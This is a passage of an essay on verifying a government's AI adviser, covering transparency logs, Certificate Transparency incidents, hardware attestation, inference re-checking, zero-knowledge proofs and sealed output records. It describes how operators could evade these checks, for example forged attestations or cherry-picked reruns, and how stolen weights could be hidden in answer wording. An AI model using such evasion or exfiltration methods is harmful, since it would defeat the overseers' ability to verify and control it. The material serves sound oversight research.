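In an early draft of the certificate specification, Laurie wrote that readers could detect a split view efficiently by comparing tree roots and consistency proofs. In the final text, published in 2021, Laurie and colleagues concede that a dishonest log can use a split view to get around the audits, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party. The two statements are compatible because the comparison does expose a split view, but the specification does not include a way for readers to make it.

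Two readers can easily compare their tree heads. If the heads cover the same number of entries, the roots should be identical. If they cover different numbers, the readers can ask the operator for a consistency proof between them. Two signed heads with the same number of entries but different roots are evidence that the readers can show to anyone, since the operator signed both. The operator also can't quietly merge the two versions later. Tomescu, Bhupatiraju and colleagues explain in *Transparency Logs via Append-Only Authenticated Dictionaries* that once an operator has shown readers different versions, those who insist on consistency proofs will hold different heads forever, so a single comparison is enough to reveal the split even years later.

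One remedy is therefore for readers to exchange tree heads routinely, which engineers call gossip. Crosby and Wallach want everyone who receives a tree head to pass it on to auditors immediately. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018) set out a draft protocol for website certificates. The draft was due to expire that July, and three years later the final specification still described such mechanisms as under development. Gossip also works only if readers can reach one another, and Tomescu and colleagues acknowledge that neither they nor earlier researchers had adequately modelled the network connections it needs. This is a serious gap if the operator is a government that can block traffic between the ministries and the outside world.

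Another remedy is for independent parties, called witnesses, to countersign tree heads. Before signing, a witness asks for a consistency proof between the last head it signed and the new one. It doesn't need to read the entries, so it can do this for a log whose contents are secret, and it has to store only one tree head.

Suppose readers accept a head only if three of five named witnesses have signed it. To keep up two versions, the operator needs three signatures on each, or six in total, so at least one of the five witnesses must sign both, which an honest witness would not do. If two signatures were enough, the operator could show one version to two witnesses and another to two others without corrupting anyone. In general, if readers require k signatures from n witnesses, a split view needs at least 2k − n dishonest witnesses. However, raising k also makes the log easier to halt. If four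 of the five must sign, two witnesses who are offline or cut off by the government can halt it.

The choice of witnesses is as important as their number. Haber and Stornetta proposed using the document's hash to select k witnesses at random from a large pool, so that a forger cannot choose witnesses who will collude. If a fraction ε of the pool is corruptible, the forger has to try about ε⁻ᵏ different documents before finding one whose witnesses are all corruptible. They note that the scheme can work even if 90% of the pool is corruptible, though by their formula it would then take about 440 signatures to push the expected number of tries past 10²⁰. If a leader can command every member of the pool, ε is 1 and adding signatures does not help.

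The oldest remedy is to print the root in a newspaper. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992), in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, suggested daily advertisements, which libraries would preserve on microfilm in many places. The company Surety has run a chain on these principles since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) has photographs of Haber with the company's hash in The New York Times. All readers of an edition see the same value, so a split view would require two versions of the newspaper. But if an operator prints a root once a week and nobody collects tree heads in between, it can rewrite up to a week of entries before the next root appears.

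### Certificate Transparency

Web browsers already depend on append-only logs at a very large scale, in a system called Certificate Transparency. When a browser opens an encrypted connection to a website, the site presents a certificate, signed by a company called a certificate authority, that ties the site's name to a public key. A careless or compromised authority can sign a certificate for a site that never asked for it, and whoever holds the matching private key may then be able to impersonate the site. In 2011, intruders used the keys of the Dutch authority DigiNotar to issue hundreds of certificates. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), that attack prompted the creation of Certificate Transparency.

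Certificate authorities submit new certificates to public logs run by Google, DigiCert, Cloudflare and others. The log returns a signed timestamp as a receipt. If the certificate doesn't appear in the log afterwards, the receipt is evidence against the log's operator. Browsers check for these timestamps before they accept a certificate. Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency* policy requires timestamps from several logs and at least two operators, so a single dishonest operator can't get a hidden certificate past the browser.

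Website owners are supposed to monitor the logs for certificates they did not order, but this is too much work for most of them. Tomescu and colleagues calculated that if 30 million owners monitored a log by downloading every new certificate, its server would have to send 99.5 GB per second. Most owners therefore leave the job to specialist firms. The researchers think this defeats the purpose of transparency, because the owners must trust the firms. One such firm, SSLMate, keeps a 51 TB database of every log's contents, according to agwa.name's *CAs Are Issuing Broken Certificates Again*.

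Google also checks the logs themselves. *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025) describes a monitor that tests whether each log is available, includes the certificates it should, and has a consistent tree. Chrome's security engineers take turns handling its alerts and aim to respond within 24 hours.

#### What the logs exposed, and what browser makers did

On 14 September 2015, a certificate authority owned by the security company Symantec issued a preliminary certificate for google.com that Google had not requested. Somogyi and Eijdenberg report in *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (2015) that Google discovered it in the logs. Chrome had required logging since that January for this type of certificate, which authorities issue to organisations after extra checks. The certificate came from an internal Symantec test and was valid for one day. Google had no reason to think it had put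 users at risk.

Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued without the knowledge of the websites' owners. Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, recounts that Google then found more with "a few minutes of work" in the logs. After a further audit, Symantec reported another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. The logs let outsiders check the company's account of its own conduct, and an adviser's log could do the same for a government's account of its chatbot.

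Chrome's developers could act on what they found. They first blocked the key in the google.com certificate, then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016. Silicon Republic's *Google finalises plans to distrust Symantec certificates* reports that a post on a security forum in January 2017 drew attention to more questionable certificates. That September, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting Symantec's existing infrastructure. According to Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI*, one Chrome release rejected certificates that this infrastructure had issued after 1 December 2017, and the next rejected those from before June 2016, when compulsory logging began. From April 2018, Chrome required logging for all new certificates from any authority.

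#### The twelve certificates that Cloudflare missed

A more recent, less encouraging case involved Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that runs a public directory service at the address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for that address without permission, apparently while testing its systems. All twelve were in the public logs, but Cloudflare, which operates logs and sells a monitoring service, learned of them only in September 2025, when outsiders reported them. Its staff misjudged the first two reports.

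Cloudflare blames its own monitoring, which did not raise alerts for certificates that covered IP addresses. It had also not switched on alerts for every domain, because it had too many legitimate certificates for anyone to review by hand. Important entries in an adviser's log could be overlooked in the same way if the operator did not record routine changes separately. Microsoft, whose software trusted Fina, responded quickly once somebody had noticed the certificates. About nine hours after being notified, it told Cloudflare that it was blocking them. The other major browser makers did not trust Fina by default and had nothing to block.

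#### Logs in 2025 and 2026

Certificate Transparency is still changing. Let's Encrypt, which both issues certificates and runs logs, is replacing its older logs with a newer design. It planned to stop adding to the older logs on 30 November 2025 and shut them down on 28 February 2026, according to Aas (2025) in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*. Chrome at first required every certificate to also carry a timestamp from a log of the older kind. DeBlasio (2025) explains in *Discussion* that this was partly a precaution in case several of the new, relatively untested logs failed at once. In November 2025, he opened a discussion about dropping the requirement.

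Chrome has also extended the duty to log. According to a DigiCert notice, Chrome's policy required authorities to begin logging all their website certificates by 15 June 2026. DigiCert has committed to logging test certificates too. Chrome can impose this rule only on authorities that want Chrome to trust them, and it did not trust Fina.

The closures matter to anyone who would copy this model because the operator of an append-only log can't change or remove entries without detection but can still shut the log down. That is tolerable for certificate logs because certificates expire. But a parliamentary inquiry might want to know how a government had configured its adviser ten years earlier, so outsiders would need to keep full copies of the log as well as its tree heads. For a few thousand entries a year, this would cost almost nothing.

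### Changes that nobody enters

Cloudflare called the discovery of Fina's certificates "a lucky one". Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the programs that use a service like 1.1.1.1 do not, so those programs would have accepted Fina's certificates even if Fina had left them out of the logs.

The main limit of any log is that it proves nothing about a change that was never entered. It can only show that the entries are the same ones somebody saw earlier. If an operator adds a line to the adviser's system prompt and writes no entry, every inclusion proof remains valid, and the witnesses keep signing in good faith. A late entry is a milder form of the same problem. Haber and Stornetta point out that a time-stamp cannot show how long a document existed before someone stamped it. An operator could change the prompt on Monday, log it on Friday, and have a correct time-stamp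 for Friday.

Outsiders might still find signs of a missing entry. If repeated questioning shows that the adviser's answers have clearly changed, but the log has no entry for that period, either the operator has hidden something or something outside the manifest caused the change. An official might also leak a system prompt that matches no entry. If the log contains commitments instead of plain hashes, the leaker would also need to supply the secret random value.

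Requiring the operator to sign an entry every day, even if only to say that nothing has changed, would help a little. A missing day would be obvious, and an operator who hid a change would have to sign a false statement. Officials may be more reluctant to sign a lie than to leave out an entry, especially if they expect to outlast the current leader. But the rule would still rely on their honesty or fear.

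#### Devices that refuse unlogged answers

Certificate Transparency deals with missing entries by relying on browsers to reject unlogged certificates. Laurie and colleagues expected this to lead authorities to log their certificates. Ministers' devices could similarly refuse to display an answer from an unlogged configuration. No published design for this seems to exist, but the parts are familiar. Each answer would come with the adviser's signed manifest, an inclusion proof, and a tree head signed by enough witnesses. The device would show the answer only if all three were valid.

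An inclusion proof alone would not be enough, because the operator could go back to last month's configuration without telling anyone and reuse the old proof, since that configuration is in the log too. The device would have to check that the manifest belonged to the latest entry and that the tree head was recent, perhaps less than a day old. The check would also depend on the manifest describing the configuration that actually produced the answer, which no log can establish.

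Strict refusal can block legitimate use. The agwa.name article describes authorities that issued certificates with timestamps from new logs that Chrome already accepted but Apple did not. Some of these certificates would not work at all on Apple devices, although nobody had tried to hide anything. A minister who loses the adviser during a crisis because a witness is offline will demand a way around the check, and will probably get one. If the device recorded each bypass and sent the record to the witnesses, there would at least be evidence of it.

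The analogy is weakest on who controls the check. Browser makers can punish a certificate authority because they do not work for it, and an authority that Chrome rejects loses much of its business. A government, however, buys its ministers' devices and decides what software they run, so a leader who wants an unlogged change can order the technicians to remove the check. Ministers used to the check might notice that it was gone, but they would need courage to ask why.

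The refusal could instead be built into the machine that runs the adviser. In *Giving State to the Stateless*, Kaptchuk, Green and Miers combine protected hardware with a public ledger, a kind of append-only log. The hardware runs one step of a program, produces a message for publication, and does not continue until it receives proof that the message is on the ledger. They propose mandatory logging as one use. An adviser's hardware could keep the weights encrypted and decrypt them only after receiving proof that the current manifest was in the log.

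Kaptchuk and colleagues acknowledge that their hardware can only stop working if its owner does not publish, and cannot force the owner to publish anything. If a leader had no other model to use, he would have to choose between a logged adviser and none. But anyone can download a capable model, so he could run one on an ordinary machine with no log and tell his ministers to consult that.

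## Proving that the recorded system gave the answer

An operator can keep an accurate manifest in an unaltered log and still answer ministers' questions with a different model. The operator could store the listed files on one server, where auditors can hash them, and send the questions to another server that runs a more flattering model. Ministers see only the text of the answer, which doesn't identify the files that produced it.

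Someone therefore has to show that the listed files produced each answer. The chip that runs the model can sign a statement about what it has loaded, an auditor can repeat the calculation, or the operator can supply a mathematical proof. These methods differ in cost, in what the auditor can see, and in whom the auditor has to trust.

### A statement signed by the chip

Some processors can set up a trusted execution environment, a region that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the region's memory, so even the machine's administrators can't read or alter what is inside. It can also produce an attestation, a signed statement about the software and files that the region loaded. The manufacturer certifies the signing key. Large models run mostly on graphics chips (GPUs), which now have a similar mode. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA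 Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes an arrangement in which the processor and the GPU each supply an attestation, and the GPU releases its encryption keys only once both attestations pass verification.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) applies attestation to an agency that uses a language model to help assess research proposals. A human panel makes the final decision, so the model is an adviser in the sense used here. The agency wants to keep its scoring rules secret because applicants would otherwise tailor their proposals to the model. Applicants want evidence that the agency used the model and rules it declared. A government with a secret system prompt faces much the same conflict.

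When the environment starts, the processor hashes the software that runs the model, the weights, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the security settings. It combines these hashes into one measurement, M, which changes if any of the parts change. An outside verifier then sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before, and the processor signs it together with the measurement:

A = Sign_CPU(M || nonce || timestamp)

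The nonce stops the operator from reusing the attestation of an honest launch after swapping the model. The verifier compares M with a reference manifest, which the agency signed when it adopted its policy and placed in a public log.

The attestation so far describes only the launch. To tie it to a particular answer, the program inside the environment joins the system prompt, the scoring rules and the proposal into the model's full input, and hashes that input. It runs the model, hashes the output, and signs a bundle containing:

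- the hashes of the original proposal, of a cleaned-up copy, and of the full input
- the measurement and the attestation
- the output, its hash, and a timestamp from an outside authority

The program signs its answers with a key it created inside the environment at launch, and the attestation certifies that the key belongs to the environment. An operator who ran another model elsewhere would not have the key and so could not sign that model's answer as if it came from the environment.

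Bicakci gives the auditor five checks. The attestation must lead back to the chip's manufacturer, and the measurement must match the reference manifest. The output must match its hash, and the proposal must match the file the agency received. The timestamp must come from a trusted authority and be earlier than any complaint.

An auditor of a government adviser should probably add a sixth check, which is to rebuild the full input and compare its hash with the recorded one. This requires permission to read the prompt. The measurement covers what the environment loaded at launch, so a badly designed program might accept a new instruction later without changing M, but the new instruction would change the hash of the full input.

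Bicakci analyses six threats, most of which have a counterpart in a government that relies on an adviser. The counterparts in the middle column are extrapolations.

| Threat to grant evaluation | Counterpart for an AI adviser | What the design does |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants write for the model | A ministry words its requests to exploit the adviser's habits | Keeps the model and its rules secret |
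| A proposal contains hidden instructions | A report in the document store contains them | Cleans documents first and records anything suspicious |
| An insider edits the scores | An aide edits the advice before the minister reads it | The signature no longer matches |
| The agency runs the wrong model or rules | The operator retunes the adviser | The measurement no longer matches the manifest |
| Someone removes part of a proposal | Someone cuts an awkward detail from the question | The hashes of the original and cleaned copies allow a comparison |
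| The hosting company reads the model or rules | The hosting company reads the secret prompt | Encrypts the memory |

The protection is incomplete even where it applies. For example, Bicakci expects some hidden instructions to get past the cleaning step, which runs outside the protected environment. If someone shortened the question before the system recorded its first hash, the bundle would contain only the shortened version. The minister's own device would need to keep a copy of the original question to reveal the change.

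The design is also deliberately narrow in aim. According to Bicakci, attestation shows only that the approved model and rules processed the unaltered input and that nobody has altered the output since. It "does not certify that the model made a good decision". If the rules are unfair, every bundle will show that the agency applied them. Like a matching hash, a valid attestation does not rule out a biased prompt or a backdoor in the approved configuration.

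Some of this already exists commercially. According to Bicakci, Microsoft Azure runs language models in protected environments and publishes a policy that specifies the approved model, software and system prompt. Speed seems to be a minor problem, because *πCreds* (2026), which builds on the same hardware, reports that many language-model workloads slow down very little. Ministers' devices that reject unlogged answers could therefore also require a bundle with each answer, which would link the manifest in the log to the text on the screen.

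### Repeating the calculation

An auditor who doesn't trust the chip can run the model again on the same question, if they have the listed weights, prompt and documents. The new answer often differs from the old one even when everyone is honest, although the two should match.

Part of the variation is deliberate, because a model chooses each token (a word or a piece of one) partly by chance. An auditor who has the recorded seed can repeat the random draws. But rounding causes further variation that the seed does not control. A computer that keeps three significant digits will calculate (1.00 + 0.004) + 0.004 as 1.00, because rounding removes each small addition. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.01. GPUs keep more digits, but they add so many numbers that the order still affects the result.

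The order can depend on the batch size, which is the number of questions the server is processing together. A minister's answer may therefore depend slightly on how many colleagues were using the adviser at that moment. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) measured the effect in models that turn text into lists of numbers for searching. Changing the batch size shifted the numbers by about one ten-millionth at 32-bit precision and one ten-thousandth at 16-bit. Such a shift is usually harmless, but if two tokens are almost tied, it can change which one the model picks, and everything the model writes after that may differ.

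*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this divergence by giving the auditor's model the question and the recorded answer together, instead of having it write a new answer. In a single pass, the model calculates which tokens it would have been likely to produce at each position. The auditor then applies the recorded seed and estimates how plausible each recorded token is, allowing for rounding. This is also faster than generating the text, because the model can process all the positions at once.

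The researchers developed the method to address a different danger, that an intruder who controls an AI company's server could smuggle out the model's weights by hiding them, bit by bit, in the wording of ordinary answers. In their design, a gateway logs every question, answer and seed, along with the model and software version. A separate verification server then reruns a random selection of the questions, and the security team investigates large discrepancies.

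They tested the check on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. Rounding left the choice of token open only about 2% of the time. For the largest model, the check reduced what an intruder could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of the amount possible without monitoring. Stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper's abstract gives the false-alarm rate as below 1%, but the body gives 0.01%, so the actual rate is unclear.

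These figures are encouraging for an adviser too, because if hardly any information can hide in the choice of words, an operator has little freedom to alter an answer and still pass. The operator could perhaps change a few synonyms, but not replace a critical assessment with a favourable one. The test in *DiFR* (2025) is closer to the adviser's case, because it checks whether the provider used the agreed weights, precision and sampling settings. According to Rinberg and colleagues, it could tell a heavily compressed copy from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An extra line in the prompt should also show up if it affects the answer. For example, a refusal to discuss the budget would look very unlikely to an auditor whose copy of the prompt contained no such ban.

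The seed is essential to this proof. Some older methods record the model's internal calculations as it processes the text and compare them later. Rinberg and colleagues point out that such a match shows only that the text passed through the model. An official could write the advice himself, run it through the approved model afterwards, and produce a matching record. If the seed is fixed and the official can't choose it, his text would contain many tokens that the model would not have picked with that seed.

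The number of answers an auditor needs to check depends on how the operator cheats. If 1% of answers are false, about 460 random checks give a 99% chance of finding at least one. But a leader may want to change the advice on a single subject. If only 5 of 10,000 answers are affected, checking 1,000 at random gives about a 41% chance of finding at least one of them. Since a cabinet asks far fewer questions than the users of a commercial service, an auditor could reasonably check every answer.

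In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) tries to remove the allowance for rounding. If the operator logs the right details, software can reproduce the rounding errors exactly, even on different hardware. The errors then become evidence of which machine and software produced the answer. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya lists the necessary details: the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions, the division of work between chips, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes while the system is running. The program that reproduces the errors is still a proof of concept and has not yet been optimised for speed.

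#### The model ledger and the inference ledger

An auditor can repeat a calculation only if the records are genuine. Rinberg and colleagues suggest keeping two Merkle trees, a "model ledger" with an entry for each version of the model and an "inference ledger" with an entry for each question and answer. The server would hash each model or record it loads and look up the hash in the relevant ledger. Other systems would store the hashes they had seen and check from time to time that they were still in the ledgers. An attacker would have to compromise many systems at once to rewrite the history. The researchers do not report having built this.

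They also assume that the logging device records every message, that the verification server runs its code honestly, and that an attacker can't predict which answers it will check. These assumptions are plausible for a company defending itself against an intruder, and for a leader who fears his subordinates, since he could put people he trusts in charge of the server. But if the leader ordered the retuning himself, he could tell those same people to skip certain answers.

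### Proofs that keep the prompt secret

Another drawback of repeating the calculation is that the auditor needs the weights and the secret prompt. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the committed weights and prompt produced a given answer without revealing either.

Proofs of this kind have required too much computation for large models, and in April 2026 Bicakci still described them as "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of weights. Rinberg and colleagues put the time at hundreds to thousands of seconds per token. That figure would make sense if every token had a separate proof, but a single proof can cover a whole finished text. Cankaya cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights.

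Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (2026) compares systems by proving time per weight and token, which is 30.2 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) for zkLLM and between 0.48 and 0.75 for Sable on a model with 32 billion weights. Part of the improvement comes from a faster GPU. Sable is also not yet zero-knowledge, so it doesn't protect the prompt. But FlashProve, which is zero-knowledge, takes 0.56 picoseconds per active weight on a large model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

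At these rates, a proof for the imagined adviser with 70 billion weights and 1,000 tokens of text would take about 35 minutes with zkLLM and about 40 seconds with FlashProve. These estimates assume that proving time grows in proportion to the size of the model and the length of the text, which is only approximately true. Sable's proofs took several times longer per active weight when a model used only a fraction of its weights. Still, at 40 seconds per answer, one GPU could prove about 2,000 answers a day. The description "prohibitive" is therefore out of date for an adviser with a few hundred users, though probably not for a chatbot with millions.

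The best figures come from specialised systems on powerful GPUs. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) took 104 seconds on an ordinary 32-thread processor to prove 16 tokens from the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million weights. The largest version tested took 526 seconds. *NanoZK* (2026) splits the work into proofs of under 4 KB each, which are easy to store, but the time needed to prove the part of the model that relates words to one another still grows with the model's size.

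Operators willing to reveal a little can use faster checks. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the operator commits to all the intermediate values of the calculation, then opens only those along certain paths. For a model with 7 billion weights, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for a full zkLLM proof. The auditor receives about 3.4 MB and can check it in 12 milliseconds. However, the opened paths include some of the weights, and checking a few paths gives weaker assurance than proving the whole calculation.

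Rounding also complicates these proofs, because proof systems work with whole numbers and GPUs use rounded decimals. A proof may therefore describe a calculation that differs very slightly from the one that produced the answer. Cankaya considers reproducing a GPU's exact rounding inside a zero-knowledge proof an open problem. Until someone solves it, the operator could run the adviser using the proof system's arithmetic, or the auditor could accept small differences, as in the statistical tests.

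### Checks between rivals

The methods described so far leave a government in charge of its own machines. Researchers who study international agreements on AI assume instead that the party under inspection is a hostile state with excellent hackers. Their work is relevant to an AI adviser because it shows what verification requires when nobody trusts the operator.

Cankaya's system overview is a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. It describes monitoring equipment for a hypothetical treaty between states such as the US and China. The equipment should fit existing data centres, cost less than 10% as much as the machines it monitors (ideally less than 1%), and be ready within weeks or months. Above all, it should have no single chain of trust. Cankaya therefore does not rely on trusted execution environments,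 because rival states are unlikely to believe that chip companies can resist foreign governments, "let alone their own governments".

Cankaya also doubts that inspectors could settle the matter by examining the chips. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon without altering its visible layout. Nuclear arms-control experts have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, but have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

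The proposed system instead monitors the cables. Devices on the data centre's network links copy the traffic, hash it, and send only the hashes to the inspecting state. The inspected state keeps the original data. The inspecting state can later pick some hashes at random and demand a check, which takes place in a sealed room inside the data centre. At least three sets of computers repeat the calculation there: one trusted by the inspected state, one by the inspecting state, and one by a third party. A verdict leaves the room only if all of them agree.

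The inspecting state may still have to use powerful GPUs that it doesn't trust. To prevent them from faking a match, a small trusted computer sends them the question but not the recorded answer, then compares their result with that answer.

If the inspected state can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed the check outright. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the cause may be faulty equipment or a false declaration, and the two sides need to investigate. Cankaya wants them to agree on the investigation procedure in advance, since a state that cheats could otherwise blame every mismatch on a malfunction. Auditors of a government AI adviser would need such a procedure too.

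Monitoring the cables could expose an answer that an operator left out of its log, if the machine was inside the monitored area. But the draft leaves many questions for its readers to answer, and some essential parts have not been built yet, such as the hardwired version of a filter that would remove hidden signals from the network traffic. The system also depends on guards or sensors that record who enters the data centre and what they touch.

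Two broader reports reach similar conclusions about readiness. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six layers of verification. Three are technical (security features in chips, devices that intercept network traffic, and sensors that measure things such as power use) and three involve people (whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence). Baker and colleagues think that each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence. For now, they expect that states could get around the technical layers, but that the layers involving people could provide some assurance with little preparation.

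Scher and Thiergart consider the adviser's problem more directly in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). States that test one another's models need to know that the tested model is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the same code and weights in a trusted execution environment during both testing and use. They expect simple versions soon, but warn that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state. Most of the other mechanisms they examined need years of research. They add that physical access can often substitute for missing technology, though this helps only if the state lets inspectors in.

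An adviser is also much smaller than the systems these reports cover. Baker and colleagues consider thousands of AI chips running for months, while the adviser's 140 GB of weights would fit on a handful of chips in an office basement. A verification scheme that could find a secret data centre might miss a second adviser in such a basement.

### Who holds the root of trust

Every verification method relies on something the verifier must accept without further proof, which engineers call the root of trust. In attestation, the verifier must accept that the chip maker certified only genuine chips, that nobody has tampered with the one in use, and that the reference manifest describes a configuration the right people approved. Each of these assumptions is harder to accept when the operator is a state.

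Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, which make the chips in the designs above, are American companies. An autocrat elsewhere can't simply order them to certify a false key, so their signatures give outsiders some independent evidence. But his security services may object to running a sensitive system on foreign hardware. If the government switches to a domestic chip maker, it may be able to make that company certify machines that attest to anything, and outsiders checking the signatures would find nothing wrong. The US government is in a similar position with American chip makers, although they could resist in court. Bicakci suggests using chips from more than one manufacturer for important decisions. This would help most if the manufacturers were in countries unlikely to cooperate.

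Physical custody is a more immediate weakness, because the operator can open the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks that researchers disclosed in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. The attacker places a small device between the memory modules and their sockets. Current processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address the same way, so an attacker who watches the encrypted traffic can work out secrets from repetitions. Preventing this requires changing the processor's hardware.

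If the stolen secret is the attestation key, the attacker can sign false statements about which software the machine loaded. *πCreds* concludes that this "completely invalidates attestation guarantees". A government could then run any model it liked on an ordinary server and attach attestations that pass verification. Bicakci also concedes that a state with detailed knowledge of a processor might be able to forge attestations.

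Chip makers do not promise to prevent this. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version of the technology, says that users must trust whoever physically hosts the machine not to attack the hardware. Cloud customers normally distrust the hosting company's software but trust the company not to attach devices to the memory. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for attesting to the properties of large models, also excludes memory devices and swapped GPUs from the threats it covers. These assumptions are reasonable for a cloud company with a reputation to protect, but much weaker for a state that owns the building, employs the technicians and has a reason to cheat.

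A government could host the adviser in a neutral party's data centre, where government technicians could not reach the machines. TEE Anchor notes that guarded data centres resist physical attacks better because access is restricted. But few leaders would want to rely on a building abroad to keep their questions confidential, even with encrypted memory. A leader worried mainly about his subordinates could more easily place the machine under guards he trusts and rely on attestation to reveal what the technicians have changed.

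The reference manifest is the easiest part for a state to control. A leader who wants different advice can get it without attacking a chip, by telling officials to approve a new manifest that adds a line to the system prompt. The processor will then correctly attest that it is running the approved configuration, and an auditor who repeats the calculation or checks a zero-knowledge proof will also find that everything matches.

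If a leader changes the adviser's prompt and issues a new manifest, outsiders with access to a well-witnessed log can see that the prompt changed, because the manifest contains a new hash for it. To hide the change, he would have to leave the old manifest in force and defeat the hardware or the auditors. In a state that can't easily forge attestation, its most useful contribution is probably that a leader who retunes the adviser has to leave a log entry.

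Outsiders who see the entry still need someone to tell them whether the new configuration deserves approval. Bicakci sees a conflict of interest when the agency that runs the model also maintains the reference manifest, and would prefer a regulator, an international standards body or a consortium to hold the manifest. A regulator the leader can dismiss would do little to resolve that conflict. An international body would be harder to pressure, but the government would have to agree to give it the manifest, and also the secret prompt if the body were to judge the configuration.

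## Recording the advice and placing copies beyond the leader's control

A government could prove that the approved configuration produced a given answer without keeping the answer itself. A hash can confirm that a text is genuine only if someone has kept the text. A later inquiry therefore needs an output record, which is a full copy of one exchange with the adviser, stored where the government can't quietly destroy it.

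### What an output record should hold

Suppose a finance minister asks the adviser whether the state can afford to keep subsidising fuel, and the adviser answers that it can for two more years. The record should hold the question, the documents supplied with it, the answer, the time, and the hash of the manifest then in force.

The recorded question has to be the exact text the model received, including earlier messages in the conversation. "Can we afford the subsidy?" and "Make the case that we can afford the subsidy" may produce similar paragraphs, but only the first is a request for advice.

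The record should include the documents the adviser read. If the adviser saw only an energy ministry forecast that assumed cheap oil, for example, a later reader without that forecast would blame the adviser for a mistake in the forecast. The documents should be saved as copies rather than links, since a web page can change after the adviser has read it.

The record has to contain the adviser's complete answer, because an aide can change the advice just by deleting a condition such as "if oil stays below $70 a barrel."

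The recorded time helps to establish whether the minister asked for advice before the decision or a week after it, when he needed a justification. The government controls its own clocks, so the operator should also enter the record's hash in the witnessed log. If the hash was logged before the cabinet met, the advice must have existed by then.

The manifest hash identifies the weights, prompt and settings that an auditor must load to repeat the calculation. Without it, if the adviser gives a different answer today, the auditor can't tell whether someone has retuned the adviser since it gave the original advice. The record also needs the random seed, for the reasons given in the discussion of repeated calculations.

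Storage is not a serious obstacle. A government that asked the adviser 2,000 questions a day, with half a megabyte of text for each, would produce about 365 GB of records a year.

### Preferred answers from an unchanged adviser

A leader can get the answer he wants without retuning the adviser by choosing what it reads. If the document store holds seven forecasts of the oil price and his office attaches only the most optimistic one, the adviser will probably find a proposed subsidy affordable. The manifest will be unchanged, and any attestation or zero-knowledge proof will still be valid.

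An auditor with the output record could compare the attached forecast with the other six in the store on that date. The choice might still be innocent, since the omitted forecasts could have been out of date. If the office supplied documents from outside the store, the auditor would have no list of alternatives and would need to know what other documents the official had.

As mentioned earlier, he can also have an aide ask repeatedly and keep one reply. Suppose the adviser would call the subsidy unaffordable nine times out of ten. The chance of at least one favourable reply in n independent attempts is

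1 − 0.9ⁿ

which is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. The record of the reply that reaches the cabinet is accurate in every detail. Only the 21 discarded replies would show how unusual it was.

The system therefore has to number every run in order and record it automatically, even if the user cancels it. If each record contains the hash of the previous one, as in the chain of log entries, a missing run leaves a gap. A minister who receives run 22 can then ask what happened in the first 21. If the aide spread his attempts over several days and accounts, someone with permission to read the records would have to search them for similar questions.

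An aide could get around this by trying different wordings on an unrecorded copy of the model until one reliably produced the favourable answer, then putting that wording to the official adviser once. The log would contain a single, innocent-looking run. Auditors could put the same question to the recorded configuration in, say, 30 neutral wordings. If only three of them led to a favourable answer, the recorded answer was not typical of the adviser. Auditors would need the old weights as well as the old records to run this test.

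### Sealing a record and splitting the key

Much of what ministers ask will be secret for good reasons, so outsiders can't simply receive a copy of everything. Escrow means depositing copies with third parties who release them only under agreed conditions. For a secret record it could work as follows:

1. The operator encrypts the record with a new random key.
2. It publishes the hash of the encrypted file in the log.
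3. It gives each custodian a copy of the encrypted file.
4. It splits the key into shares, gives each custodian one, and destroys the original key.

The custodians can't read the file, but they can each check that their copy matches the public hash. A separate encryption key for each record, or for each day, would let a court open the advice on the subsidy without opening the advice on a military operation.

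The standard way to split a key is Shamir's secret sharing. Suppose the key is the number 11 and any three of five custodians should be able to recover it. The operator picks two random numbers, here 3 and 5, and uses them to define a curve that has the value 11 at x = 0:

f(x) = 11 + 3x + 5x²

All the arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 17. The custodians receive the values at x = 1 to 5, which are 2, 3, 14, 1 and 15. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind. The first three custodians can therefore recover the key by calculating

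3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 14 = 11

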